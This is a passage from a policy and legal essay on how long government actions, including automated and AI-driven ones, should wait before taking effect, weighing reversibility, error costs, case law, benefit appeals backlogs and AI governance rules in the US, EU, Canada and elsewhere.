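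Whether an action should wait depends on *L* as well as *r*. Suppose 2% of actions are wrong, and each wrong action does $50 of harm, none of it recoverable. A wait that catches half of the errors saves 50 cents per action but costs $20, so it is not worthwhile even though the harm is permanent. If a wrong action instead does $200,000 of harm and 95% is recovered, each error still leaves a $10,000 loss and costs $300 to repair. At the same error and catch rates, the wait saves $103 per action. A rule based only on reversibility would delay the first kind of action rather than the second.

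### Whether officials can sort actions in advance

The formula also requires an agency to know *r* before it acts, which is hard because the same action affects people differently. In the case of the mistaken parking fine, the city can't tell which drivers are short of money.

To set a general rule, the agency only needs to know what happens on average to people whose benefits it stops. It can find out by following up a sample of past cases, including those where nobody complained. But an average can hide a few very large losses. If 95 out of 100 people recover fully and five lose their homes, most of the harm is in those five cases. The agency can use the wait to help find such cases if it asks in the notice whether the action would cause lasting harm and lets staff hold a case longer when the answer is yes.

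Agencies also have a reason to classify their own actions as easily reversed, since that lets them act sooner. An outside auditor could check the follow-up data, which show what correction has recovered so far. This seems more promising than asking officials to predict *r* from a description of the software.

### When the delay does the irreversible harm

Delay can also have irreversible effects. Sunstein makes this point about environmental precautions, which can cause irreversible losses. The OECD gives the example of money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, and concludes that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents.

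Waiting can do harm when a government action is urgent. If officials wait before arresting a violent man, he may hurt someone. If they wait before stopping a large fraudulent payment, the money may be abroad by morning. Delay also makes little sense for favorable decisions. Social Security uses a model to select disability claims for quick approval. A mandatory wait before paying those claims would harm sick people to prevent errors that mostly cost the government money.

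*K* should include all of this, and rare disasters can make up most of it. In the mostly permanent example, waiting saved $110 per action and cost $20. Suppose that one held action in every 10,000 leads to a $1 million loss that no one can repair. That adds an average of $100 per action, which raises *K* to $120. Waiting now costs more than it saves, so the actions should no longer wait. An agency that counted only its storage and staff costs would wrongly keep holding them.

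The objection is right about what to count, but it does not show that delay is generally dangerous. If officials can recognize urgent cases, they can release those immediately and hold the rest, which brings *K* back toward $20. Exceptions invite abuse, like the "exceptional circumstances" in the humanities termination letters, so an official who uses one should have to say what would happen during the wait, and someone should later check whether that was true.

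For some actions, permanent harm is likely whether the agency acts or waits, as with an order to detain someone who may be dangerous or may be the wrong person. No fixed wait is safe in these cases. A review within hours may be the best an agency can do, and it might have to happen after the arrest.

### The government's own irreparable harm

In all these calculations, *K* has been an amount of money. The Supreme Court has recently treated blocking a government policy as irreparable harm in itself, and that harm has no dollar amount. If a waiting period caused such harm, an agency could not include it in the formula.

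In a 1977 opinion that let California enforce a law on car dealerships, Justice Rehnquist described several practical harms and then added, almost as an afterthought, that a state suffers "a form of irreparable injury" whenever a court stops it from carrying out a statute. *The Regrettable Rebirth of “Irreparable Harm to the Government”* (Yaradi, 2026) traces the idea to this opinion. Chief Justice Roberts repeated the claim in 2012, in a case about taking DNA samples from people charged with crimes.

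*Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) concerned an executive order limiting birthright citizenship, which district judges had barred the government from applying to anyone. The Supreme Court majority limited these universal injunctions and held that they cause irreparable harm by intruding on another branch of government and keeping it from enforcing its policies against people outside the case. The majority had reason to see little harm in narrowing the injunctions, since the plaintiffs would stay protected.

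Later orders relied on similar reasoning without that reassurance. Yaradi discusses an order that let the government require passports to show the holder's sex at birth, and Justice Kavanaugh's opinion supporting an order that allowed certain immigration stops around Los Angeles. Neither case involved a universal injunction. Even before CASA, in Trump v. Wilcox, the Court had held that the government risked more harm from keeping dismissed members of two federal boards in office than the members did from being removed. Justice Kagan answered that the president had no pressing need to remove them right away. Officials made all of these decisions, with no documented use of AI.

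Critics argue that the Court has stretched its precedents. Shapiro (2025), in *Whose irreparable harm?*, finds that the older opinions also relied on concrete harms. In the 1993 case that the CASA majority mainly cited, Justice O'Connor pointed to the considerable administrative work of identifying immigrants and processing their applications. The citizenship injunctions, by contrast, required no action from the government. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that, on the majority's view, "the President is harmed, irreparably, whenever he cannot do something he wants to do". A critic published by the libertarian Cato Institute also doubted that having to delay the citizenship order should count as irreparable injury.

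A year later the Court held the order itself unconstitutional, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision*. That ruling is consistent with CASA, which concerned only how far an injunction may reach. But it shows why it is difficult to count every blocked policy as a harm. The public loses nothing legitimate by waiting for an unlawful policy, and when a court issues an interim order, no one knows for certain whether the policy is lawful.

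The government's complaint is sometimes much more concrete. When the Court let the National Institutes of Health stop paying research grants in August 2025, Kavanaugh thought both sides faced serious harm, but he sided with the government because the researchers had not promised to return the money if they lost. The majority had reasoned similarly in the teacher-training case. That kind of harm does fit the formula, because an agency can estimate how much it would pay out during a wait and how much of that it would never get back.

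There is also a serious argument against long delays. The law professor Jonathan Adler, whom Yaradi quotes, says that an administration has only so long to carry out what it was elected to do, and opponents can win by delaying it until its time runs out. An administration can't recover that time, just as a prisoner can't recover time spent in a cell. How much this matters depends on the total delay. A 30-day wait takes about 2% of a four-year term, but a program that needs ten of these waits in a row loses a fifth of the term. An injunction that lasts two years takes half.

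A waiting period set by Congress is in a better legal position than an injunction. Rehnquist's remark was about statutes passed by the people's representatives, which would include a required wait. A judge who enforced the wait would be carrying out the legislature's decision, so on Rehnquist's reasoning the injury would come from ignoring it. Yaradi makes a similar point about Wilcox, where the statute protected the board members from dismissal without cause.

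The Court let the president dismiss them anyway because it put his constitutional power ahead of their statutory protection. The government could make the same argument against a required wait before removing senior officials, and perhaps before acting in foreign affairs. It would have much more trouble applying that argument to benefits or tax records, where Congress already decides what agencies may do.

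## Laws that already tie waiting time to reversibility

Courts and legislatures have been setting waits of this kind for more than fifty years, mostly with human officials in mind. They don't use a formula, but they often consider the factors the formula measures, including how much of a mistake the government could correct afterward.

### Welfare and disability benefits

In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified for welfare could have the payments stopped. The recipient got a letter and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, but she could not speak to that official. If the official agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped at once. She could then have a full hearing, and if she won, she got back everything the city had wrongly withheld.

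In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the government must hold a hearing before cutting off welfare benefits. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing. He added that someone busy finding food and shelter is less able to fight the welfare office, which makes a wrongful cut less likely to be corrected. Brennan accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people until their hearings and would probably never recover the money. In the 2025 teacher-training case, the majority treated the difficulty of recovering money as a reason to stop paying.

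Under *Goldberg*, the government must wait until it has held a fairly simple hearing, at which the recipient can speak and question witnesses. Brennan thought seven days' notice could be enough. The federal rules for Medicaid, which provides health coverage to people with low incomes, are more exact. A state must normally give ten days' notice before ending someone's coverage, and a person who asks for a hearing within that time keeps the coverage until the decision. The state can give five days' notice instead if it has verified facts that point to probable fraud.

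Six years after *Goldberg*, the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968 for anxiety and back trouble. In 1972 a state agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he had recovered. It told him why and let him reply in writing, but he could get an oral hearing only after the payments stopped. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that this procedure was enough.

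Powell weighed three factors that American courts still use to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires. These factors closely match the terms of the waiting formula.

| What Powell weighed | Terms in the formula | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| The private interest at stake | *L*, *r* and *C* | Winners receive arrears, and most recipients need the money less than people on welfare do |
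| The risk of error, and how far more procedure would reduce it | *p* and *q* | Doctors' reports are fairly reliable, so an oral hearing adds little |
| The government's interest | *K* | More hearings, and payments to ineligible people that it would mostly never recover |

Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so Powell reasoned that a worker who wrongly lost them might have savings, a spouse's wages or other public aid. He also wrote that someone who eventually wins receives "full retroactive relief".

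### Was Powell right about back payment?

An earlier part of Powell's opinion gives a reason to doubt it. Eldridge had skipped the ordinary appeals, so he first had to show that his constitutional claim could not wait for them. Powell accepted that Eldridge had at least a plausible claim that a wrongful cut would hurt him in ways that back payments could not repair. But when Powell turned to the merits, he treated back payments as full relief and did not explain why he no longer counted that harm.

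Brennan, now dissenting from Powell, cited the oral argument, according to which the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, so that the couple and their children slept in one bed. This was a lawyer's account, not a court's finding, but paying the benefits later would not reverse a foreclosure. Powell conceded that more than a year passed between the cutoff and a decision after a hearing, and that people who qualify because they cannot work have little chance of finding a temporary job.

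Later experience supports Brennan. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration ended disability benefits for nearly half a million people in a mass review, and around 200,000 of them got their benefits back on appeal. Congress responded in 1983 by giving recipients most of what Eldridge had asked for, letting them keep their payments until an administrative judge had heard the case. It later made the change permanent. Recipients have to request continued payments within ten days of the notice, and those who lose owe the money back unless the agency waives the debt.

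None of this proves that the Court decided the case wrongly, because Powell had other reasons. The parties had given him error rates that ranged from 3.3% of all terminations to 58.6% of those that recipients had pursued to a hearing. Suppose that a benefit is worth $1,000 a month, a hearing takes a year and catches every error, and the government never recovers a dollar from the people who lose. These thresholds show how much unrepaired harm each wrongful cut would have to do before it made sense to wait for the hearing:

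| Share of terminations that are wrong | Hearing after 12 months | Hearing after one month |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | About $352,000 | About $29,000 |
| 58.6% | About $8,500 | About $700 |

Neither error rate is right for this purpose, because the lower one misses every mistake that nobody appealed and the higher one covers only people with a reason to appeal. Some of those people won with new medical evidence, so the original decisions in their cases may have been reasonable. If payments continued only for people who requested a hearing, the true error rate among them would probably be much nearer the higher figure at first, and would fall as more people requested one.

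Powell's result was therefore defensible given the cost of a year-long wait, but back payment was a weak argument for it. He also held that procedures should suit typical cases, not rare exceptions. That approach gives little weight to a family that loses its house if most families manage. The slow hearings did the most damage because they made it expensive for the government to keep paying benefits until the hearing and harmful to Eldridge if it stopped sooner. A hearing within a month would have eased both problems.

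### A conversation before dismissal

In 1980, the Cleveland school board dismissed James Loudermill, a security guard, because he had not disclosed a felony conviction when he applied. He said he had thought it was a misdemeanor, but nobody asked him about it before he was dismissed. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that public employees who can be dismissed only for cause must first be told the charges and the evidence and have a chance to respond. The Court called this "an initial check against mistaken decisions". A full hearing can follow the dismissal, and the Court did not regard the long delay in Loudermill's own appeal as a separate violation.

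The Court reasoned that losing a job is severe and that a dismissed worker may have trouble finding another. It set no minimum number of days, so a meeting could satisfy the rule within an afternoon. Statutes often require more time. Most permanent federal employees get 30 days' notice of a dismissal for misconduct or poor performance, and at least seven days to reply.

In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Court had held that lost pay and a damaged reputation do not ordinarily justify an injunction that keeps a dismissed federal employee in her job. That decision is easier to reconcile with *Loudermill* when the burden of waiting, *K*, is considered. An injunction could keep an unwanted employee in place for months, whereas listening to Loudermill for an hour would have placed almost no burden on the board. When *K* is that small, even a modest chance of catching a mistake justifies waiting.

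The Court also suggested that an employer could suspend a worker with pay if it thought keeping him on the job was dangerous. The employer can then take away his keys and computer access at once, which is easy to undo, and delay the harder-to-reverse step of firing him.

### Thirty days after a computer match

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 comes closer than any other American statute to a general delay requirement for automated decisions. It requires agencies to verify more than a name. If a match turned up a bank account, for example, the agency must confirm how much was in it and whether and when the recipient could use the money. The agency must then notify the recipient of its findings and wait before acting. The wait lasts as long as the program's own rules give the recipient to respond, or 30 days if they set no period. An agency may act sooner if waiting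 could endanger public health or safety.

Carol Dunne would have had those 30 days if no other period applied to her allowance. Congress based the requirement on the source of the evidence, because a match can confuse two people or rely on old data, and not on whether the action can be reversed. A recipient who stands to lose $20 a month therefore waits as long as one who stands to lose everything. In terms of the formula, Congress was responding to a high *p* and trying to raise *q*.

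The wait is well designed because somebody has to look into the case while it lasts. Its coverage is less sensible, because the Act exempts some law enforcement matches. A mistaken match that leads to an arrest may therefore get no wait, even though an arrest is much harder to remedy than a missed payment.

### German orders that stop when someone objects

In the United States, someone who challenges an official order usually has to persuade a judge to suspend it, but under section 80 of Germany's administrative courts code, filing a challenge normally suspends the order automatically. This is called suspensive effect.

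Suppose a city orders a homeowner to tear down an extension. She generally has a month to object, and the city normally cannot send in a demolition crew before then. If she objects, the order stays suspended while the authorities and then the courts review it, although the suspension can end some months after a first court rules against her. The wait is therefore no longer than a month if she accepts the order, but can last for years if she fights it. The rule applies whether software issues the order or an official signs it.

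Some of the exceptions apply to actions that can be reversed. A challenge does not suspend a demand for taxes or other public charges, because the state depends on steady revenue and can refund the money. If the homeowner disputes a €400 sewer fee, she still has to pay it while her challenge is pending. An urgent police order also takes effect at once, even when its effects can't be undone. An officer who clears a street during a bomb scare can't wait a month for objections, although he can't make up for the residents' lost evening if he was wrong. In the formula, the first case has a high *r* and the second has a high *K*.

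An authority can also order immediate enforcement in other cases. It normally has to explain in writing why this particular order cannot wait, and a court can restore the suspension. In a 1973 deportation case, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described a way to balance the interests that is close to a sliding scale. A person's claim to protection grows stronger the heavier the burden is and the more the measure would cause changes that cannot be undone.

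German law does not apply that principle evenly. An objection does not suspend a cut to basic income support for jobseekers, so the recipient must ask a social court for an interim order. The law therefore gives the extension automatic protection that it denies to a poor family's food money. This is almost the reverse of *Goldberg*, and it seems to rest on the assumption that a late benefit payment is like a late refund of a sewer fee.

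### Expulsion and the risk of torture

The European Court of Human Rights has explicitly made irreversible harm a reason to suspend expulsions automatically. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), an Eritrean journalist had sought asylum at a Paris airport. He could ask a judge for an urgent order, but the request did not legally prevent France from removing him in the meantime. The court held that when someone has substantial grounds to fear torture or similar treatment after an expulsion, a challenge must automatically stop the expulsion because the harm would be irreversible. France argued that officials waited for the judge in practice, but the court required a legal guarantee because officials might not always wait.

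The delay lasts until an independent body has examined the claim closely, but it need not continue through every later appeal. In *A.M. v. the Netherlands* (2016), the court accepted a second appeal that did not suspend removal, because the first appeal had already suspended it.

The court has not extended automatic suspension to every expulsion. In *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), France had deported a Brazilian man from French Guiana less than an hour after he filed his challenge. He had lived there with his family since childhood. The court found a violation because no judge had a real chance to examine the case. But it held that a threat to family life, unlike a threat of torture, does not always require automatic suspension. Four years later, in *Khlaifia v. Italy*, it did not require suspension for Tunisians who objected to a collective expulsion but did not claim they would be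 in danger at home.

De Souza Ribeiro returned to French Guiana and eventually received a residence permit, which gives the distinction some support. But he could not recover the months he spent away from his family. His case differs from a torture case mainly in the size of the loss. Like its German counterpart, the Strasbourg court is in effect judging how much harm would remain after correction, and permanence is only part of that.

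In Nken v. Holder, the US Supreme Court considered whether deported people who win their cases can return. The European Court of Human Rights first considers what may happen to them while they are away. That is the better question when they risk torture, but it matters less when they risk losing a job.

### Rules written for AI

Rules written for AI often mention reversibility, but they mostly delay an agency's use of the software rather than the actions the software takes. An agency may have to test a system for months before using it, but the system's decisions can then take effect immediately.

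Canada's directive on automated decisions, which remains in force, has four impact levels, based partly on how reversible a decision's effects are. Higher levels require more safeguards, such as outside review of the system, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. No level requires a waiting period before the decision takes effect. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments had looked for the standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one (openparliament.ca).

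UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. It calls for a person to make the final determination when a decision's effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or when lives may depend on it. The recommendation is not binding and sets no waiting period. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. Human approval may achieve very little. The supervisor in Dunne's case made the final determination about 20,000 people after looking at a few dozen entries.

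*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memorandum by White House budget director Russell Vought, sets the current rules for American federal agencies. It defines "high-impact" AI by how strongly a system's output affects people, not by whether the effect can be reversed. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and offer appeals where appropriate. They had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were doing so. The memorandum sets no waiting period for individual decisions.

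The main sanction in M-25-21 is that an agency must stop using a system that does not meet the minimum requirements. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace this rule to the Biden administration's version. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, and small, short pilots are exempt. The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules people have written. A plain comparison of two lists, like the one that stopped Dunne's allowance, would probably not be covered, although the 1988 Act would still apply.

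The Biden version also required agencies to give people notice and a way to opt out. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) points out that M-25-21 dropped both requirements. Someone who doesn't know that software influenced a decision is less likely to challenge it in time. The paper also distinguishes a duty that binds an agency from a right that a person can invoke. The hearing in *Goldberg* is a right in this sense, because a recipient can sue if the city stops her welfare without a hearing.

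Article 7 of the EU AI Act makes reversibility a criterion for adding a use to the high-risk list. The European Commission must also consider whether EU law already offers effective redress, not counting claims for damages. That exclusion is sensible, since damages only compensate for harm and don't reverse it. Listing a use triggers duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but not a general waiting period for decisions.

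Those duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses until December 2, 2027, and left the wording of Article 7 unchanged. One reason was the lack of technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Agencies can meanwhile keep using many of the systems that the law classes as high-risk, so the delay protects the people who build and run the software rather than the people it affects.

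One provision of the EU AI Act, *Article 14*, does delay individual actions. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or another physical trait, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The wait has no fixed length, so two available officers might need only a few minutes. That suits arrests, where a 30-day pause would be unworkable. But the EU or a member state can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if its law treats a second check as disproportionate. A false match is most likely to lead to detention in those fields. This rule, too, will not apply until December 2027.

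## A schedule of delays for different kinds of action

Payments, personnel, data and enforcement are each too broad a category for a single delay. Dismissing one clerk and dissolving her whole office are both personnel actions, but the dissolution is much harder to undo. The table therefore ranks ten specific actions, starting with those where correction usually recovers the most. It assumes that each action was a mistake and that the agency has admitted it. The order is a judgment, and neighboring rows could easily be swapped.

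| Action | What comes back exactly | What takes repair, and at what cost | What stays lost | Recovery window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a record that has a full backup | The record as of the backup | Later entries, which staff must re-enter | The effects of decisions officials made without it | Until someone relies on the gap or the backup expires |
| Sending a payment by mistake | The money, if the bank can pull it back | Money the payee has moved, through billing, offset or a lawsuit | Whatever the payee has spent and cannot repay | Five banking days for an ordinary transfer, almost none for an instant one |
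| Stopping a benefit | Future payments | Arrears, at the cost of calls, paperwork and perhaps an appeal | A home, a day-care place or medical care missed in the meantime | Until the first bill the person cannot pay |
| Canceling a grant | The award on paper, while the funds last | The project, with new staff and a revised plan | Research seasons, and students who have left | Until the recipient lets people go or the funds expire |
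| Dismissing one worker | The post, if it is still vacant | Back pay and pension credit, often after a long appeal | Time in her career, and whatever she sold to get by | Until the employer fills the post or she takes another |
| Revoking permission to live and work in a country | The entry in the issuing agency's file | The job, bank account and other records that depended on it, one office at a time | Lost wages and abandoned plans | Until an employer or another agency acts on it |
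| Dissolving a unit | Its name and budget | A trained staff, after much hiring | Experience, and work that nobody did | Until its people find other jobs |
| Disclosing a private record | Nothing, once someone has read it | Account numbers and other details the owner can change | Secrecy | Until the recipient opens it |
| Detaining a person | Freedom, from the moment of release | A lost job or home | Every hour in the cell | None |
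| Deporting a person | The legal right to live in the country | The journey back, which takes money, papers and sometimes another government's help | Months with family or, at worst, a life | Until the plane leaves |

A dissolved unit ranks below a dismissed worker partly because the unit may be responsible for correcting mistakes. *Corrective Closure Ownership*, an essay on how governments should finish and reopen decisions, points out that closing an agency or dismissing its experts can destroy the ability to repair anything else. If a benefits agency dissolves its appeals office, a stopped benefit also becomes harder to restore.

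### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an illustration that no agency has tested. It applies to decisions against someone's interests and to outgoing payments, whether software or a person chose the case.

| Rule | Actions it covers | Illustrative wait |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once and log | Deleting a record with a tested backup; sending a routine payment that a bank can reverse | None |
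| Hold for a short fixed period | Sending a large instant payment; deleting records in bulk | Two working days |
| Give notice and a chance to answer | Stopping a benefit; canceling a grant; dismissing one worker; revoking a permission | 21 days after the notice arrives |
| Wait for an independent decision | Dissolving a unit; disclosing a private record outside the agency; detaining or deporting someone | Until a judge, or a reviewer who does not answer to the official proposing the action, has decided |

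The fixed waits depend on two lengths of time. Let *w* be the recovery window and *c* the time a challenger needs, after learning of the decision, to obtain an order that stops it. The order arrives in time only if the hold and the window together last at least that long, so the shortest useful hold is

h = c − w

or zero if *w* is longer than *c*.

Suppose Carol Dunne needs ten days to find help, four to prepare her papers and fourteen to get an interim ruling, which makes *c* 28 days. If the rent she cannot pay falls due a week after the missed payment, *w* is seven days and the hold should be 21 days. If the action is disclosing her medical file, there is no recovery window once someone reads it, so *w* is zero and the hold should be the full 28 days.

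The delay a payment needs may depend on how quickly the agency finds its own mistakes. If its checks find duplicate payments within two working days and the bank allows five days for a reversal, the payment can go out immediately. If the agency sends the same money by instant transfer, it should hold the money for those two days first.

A hold protects almost nobody who needs a judge's ruling if it ends even a day before the judge can rule. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, created a similar mismatch in 2020, when it used a statistical algorithm to set grades for exams canceled because of the pandemic. *Corrective Closure Ownership* reports that exam boards had up to 84 days to process appeals, while universities were already filling their places. Ofqual dropped the algorithm four days after publishing the results. An estimated 15,000 students rejected by their first-choice universities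 would have met their offers with the grades their teachers had proposed.

The hold needs to last only until someone can issue an interim order, not until a final judgment. Whether even that wait is justified depends on the error-cost formula.

### How other schemes grade irreversible actions

*Corrective Closure Ownership* makes the proposal closest to this one, though it doesn't specify delays in days. It proposes quick decisions and simple appeals for small fines and routine permits. For rules about who qualifies for benefits over several years, it requires recorded reasons, a named official responsible for corrections and a way to obtain compensation. For imprisonment, deportation to a place where the person would be in danger, and the abolition of institutions, it recommends delay, approval by more than one office and, where possible, an appeal before the decision takes effect.

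It also notes that stopping someone's benefits becomes effectively irreversible if she cannot afford to appeal. That is a good reason to require notice beforehand, even though the agency can make up the missed payments later.

Schemes for AI agents mostly regulate approval. Waghmare and Sufi would let an agent make a restorable change and report it afterward. For a change that can be compensated for but not restored, the agent would need approval or a budget approved in advance. A person would have to approve each hard-to-recover action, and an agent could never take an irreversible one on its own authority. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly calls for more evidence and independent review for actions that are harder to repair, and adds that people need time to contest them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the burden of oversight can remove much of the benefit of using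 an autonomous agent.

Approval and delay are different protections, because an official can approve a long list before anyone on it has had a chance to object.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, describes a company called Dayos that uses a similar grading for its own IT support. Dayos scored each type of request by how much damage a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests after the user confirms the proposed fix, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

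Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, but Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access in their hard-to-recover class. The stricter rating seems right for government files, because users still know what they read after their accounts are closed.

Reversibility can have little effect on a system's risk score when it is one item in a long questionnaire, as it is in Canada. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's May 2026 update, all the questions about impact, including reversibility, account for at most 52 of 169 risk points, or 31%. A system with the highest possible impact score and no other points would be in Level II, where software may decide without a person. A real system would probably score points elsewhere, but a department should not need those points to justify caution about a permanent harm.

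### Acting provisionally in hard cases

The schedule's delays are a mistake when waiting would itself cause the damage. In those cases an agency can often take a *provisional action* instead, which takes effect immediately but lapses on a set date unless someone separately decides to confirm it. A provisional action should also do much less harm than the final one. Dunne's suspension was officially temporary, but she still could not pay for day care.

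Suppose an agency pays a company $400,000, and software then links the company's bank account to a fraud ring. If the agency gives 21 days' notice before acting, the owner can move the money abroad within hours. The agency should seek a freeze on the disputed sum for five working days, tell the company as soon as the freeze begins, and need a judge's approval to extend it. At 5% a year, a mistaken week-long freeze costs the company less than $400 in interest. It could cost far more if the company cannot pay its staff, so the order should let it withdraw money for wages.

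A two-day hold is too long for a family that needs emergency money after a flood, especially if a weekend extends it. The agency can pay immediately and finish its checks later. Paying $500 a week instead of $6,000 at once would limit the loss from a false claim without leaving a real victim with nothing. If the family turns out to be ineligible, the agency can recover the money in installments without treating an honest mistake as fraud.

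Detention is harder to make provisional. If a man has threatened to kill his former wife and is driving to her house, the police should arrest him without waiting for a hearing. A judge can review the arrest within 48 hours, and the police can release him sooner if they have the wrong man. These steps limit the harm of a wrongful arrest but cannot undo it. If software identified him, officers should check the match another way en route, as long as that does not slow them down.

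A disclosure can't be undone once someone has read the record. If police need a patient's address to stop an attack that evening, the hospital agency should send only the address to a named officer, forbid other uses, and have a judge review the disclosure the next day. The judge can stop the police from using the address for anything else, and the prospect of review can discourage false claims of urgency.

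An agency can also reduce the drawbacks of waiting by holding only the steps that depend on the disputed decision. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes this for software agents, and proposes checking the facts again before any held step goes ahead. In Dunne's case, the agency would hold the suspension, the message to the county and the bill for $4,200, but would still process her change of address. On day 21 it would check her travel record again before stopping anything.

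### When appeals arrive faster than decisions

An action that is easy to reverse once can be hard to reverse 100,000 times, usually because too few people are available to examine the cases. *Corrective Closure Ownership* draws this distinction between a single denial of benefits and an automated system that produces millions of them.

The tribunal that hears British benefit and child-support appeals received 46,000 cases and closed 31,000 between April and June 2026, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). It had about 129,000 open at the end of June, though that count may be some 5,000 too high. The closed cases had taken an average of 37 weeks. Claimants won 60% of those that went to a hearing, or roughly 12,000 cases. These figures cover all appeals to the tribunal, whether or not software played a part in the original decision.

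At 31,000 cases a quarter, the tribunal would need about 54 weeks to clear the backlog of 129,000, even if no new cases arrived. If arrivals and decisions continued at their current rates, the backlog would grow by 15,000 a quarter. After a year it would reach 189,000, and someone joining the queue then would wait about 79 weeks.

Suppose a department stops 100,000 benefits in one night and 10% of the recipients appeal. The extra 10,000 cases add more than four weeks to the wait for everyone who appeals afterward, including people who were not in the batch. Those who win still get arrears, but many will have run out of money long before then.

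Canada has a smaller version of the same problem. The Social Security Tribunal of Canada's first-level division received 1,069 new income-security appeals and concluded 489, according to the Tribunal's *Caseload statistics from April 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026*. The number waiting rose by 43% in those three months, from 1,351 to 1,931.

A limit on batch size can prevent an agency from taking more actions than it can correct. Let *s* be the number of extra cases that reviewers can decide each week after handling their normal work, and *f* the share of a batch that will need an individual decision. The reviewers have the hold, *h*, and then the recovery window, *w*, both now measured in weeks. The largest batch they can handle is

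B = s × (h + w) ÷ f

With 500 extra decisions a week, a three-week hold, a one-week recovery window and 10% of cases needing review, the limit is 20,000 cases. If 59% needed review, which is the share of British Child Benefit suspensions that turned out to be wrong, the limit would fall to about 3,400.

If a batch exceeds the limit, the agency should split it, hire more reviewers or use the next stricter rule in the schedule. The limit should cover all similar actions in the same four weeks. Otherwise, the agency could run 19,000 tonight and another 19,000 tomorrow.

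The agency won't know *f* before it starts, so its first batch should be small. It might act on 1,000 cases and pause if more than 50 prove wrong. *Corrective Closure Ownership* similarly suggests reviewing the whole system if appeals succeed at a high rate.

For both tribunals, *s* is already below zero, so the formula allows no batch that would send them more appeals. The agency would have to review the cases itself or find errors it can reverse in bulk, as HMRC did with its payroll check. Bulk corrections reduce *f* because nobody has to examine those cases individually.

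AI might also increase *s*. Caputo argues that another AI reviewer costs little to start, and that the alternative is often no review at all. But a second program given the same travel records would probably repeat the mistake about Dunne's canceled flight. It would be safer to let the AI reviewer restore a payment when it finds an error but not reject an appeal. Its mistakes would then cause some overpayments, and claimants would keep their right to a human decision.

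### Does risk vary more within programs than between them?

Martin, Surani and colleagues, in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, object to applying one set of safeguards to every use of AI in benefits. Their example is unemployment insurance, where software can read a scanned form, translate a document, queue cases, flag a claim as fraudulent or decide a claim by itself. They argue that risk may vary more among these uses than between benefits and other fields.

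They also warn that burdensome safeguards can preserve a slow system that already does harm. Before the pandemic, American states paid 97% of first unemployment claims on time, but the figure fell below 60% when applications surged. Stanford RegLab (2023) similarly warned the White House budget office in a letter that separate appeals for AI decisions could overwhelm an agency.

The objection is persuasive against a rule that covers all AI in a benefits office, but weaker against this schedule, which applies to official actions. Reading a form requires no wait, while stopping someone's benefit requires notice whether a program or a clerk started the process. People would use the existing appeal system, so the agency would not need a separate one for AI.

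Applying the rule to the action also catches mistakes by software that looks harmless. *Corrective Closure Ownership* describes an Indiana welfare system from the mid-2000s in which scanners misread or lost documents, and the system then automatically denied people food and medical benefits for failing to cooperate. Martin and colleagues treat text recognition as a low-risk use, and in many offices it is, but a rule that exempted the scanners because they made no decisions could have missed the source of the harm. A notice before each denial would have given people a chance to send the documents again.

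Within each row, the same cut still hurts some families much more than others. Besides asking about hardship in the notice, the agency could act at once on amounts below a small threshold, provided it refunds mistakes without requiring an appeal.

### Officials who choose the wrong label

If a label determines how long an action must wait, officials in a hurry have a reason to mislabel it. The federal "high-impact" label, which requires extra testing and monitoring, offers some evidence. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, the Department of Health and Human Services gave the label to only two of its nearly 450 uses of AI and removed it from several others. FedScoop also found that the Department of Energy had removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory.

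Neither change proves evasion. Copilot is a general office assistant, and most of its uses at a laboratory probably have little effect on the public. Across the government, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 110 systems that agencies decided were not high-impact, although they belong to categories that the rules presume are. Someone outside the agencies would have to examine them to find out how many of those decisions were sound.

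Public labels at least make such an examination possible. Vought's memorandum requires agencies to update their inventories every year, so outsiders can see which labels have changed. The schedule should likewise require an agency to publish its classifications and the reason for any change to a less strict one. If an outside auditor finds that an agency has mislabeled an action, the agency should hold every similar action that has not yet taken effect until the proper wait has passed, so that officials gain less time by cheating.

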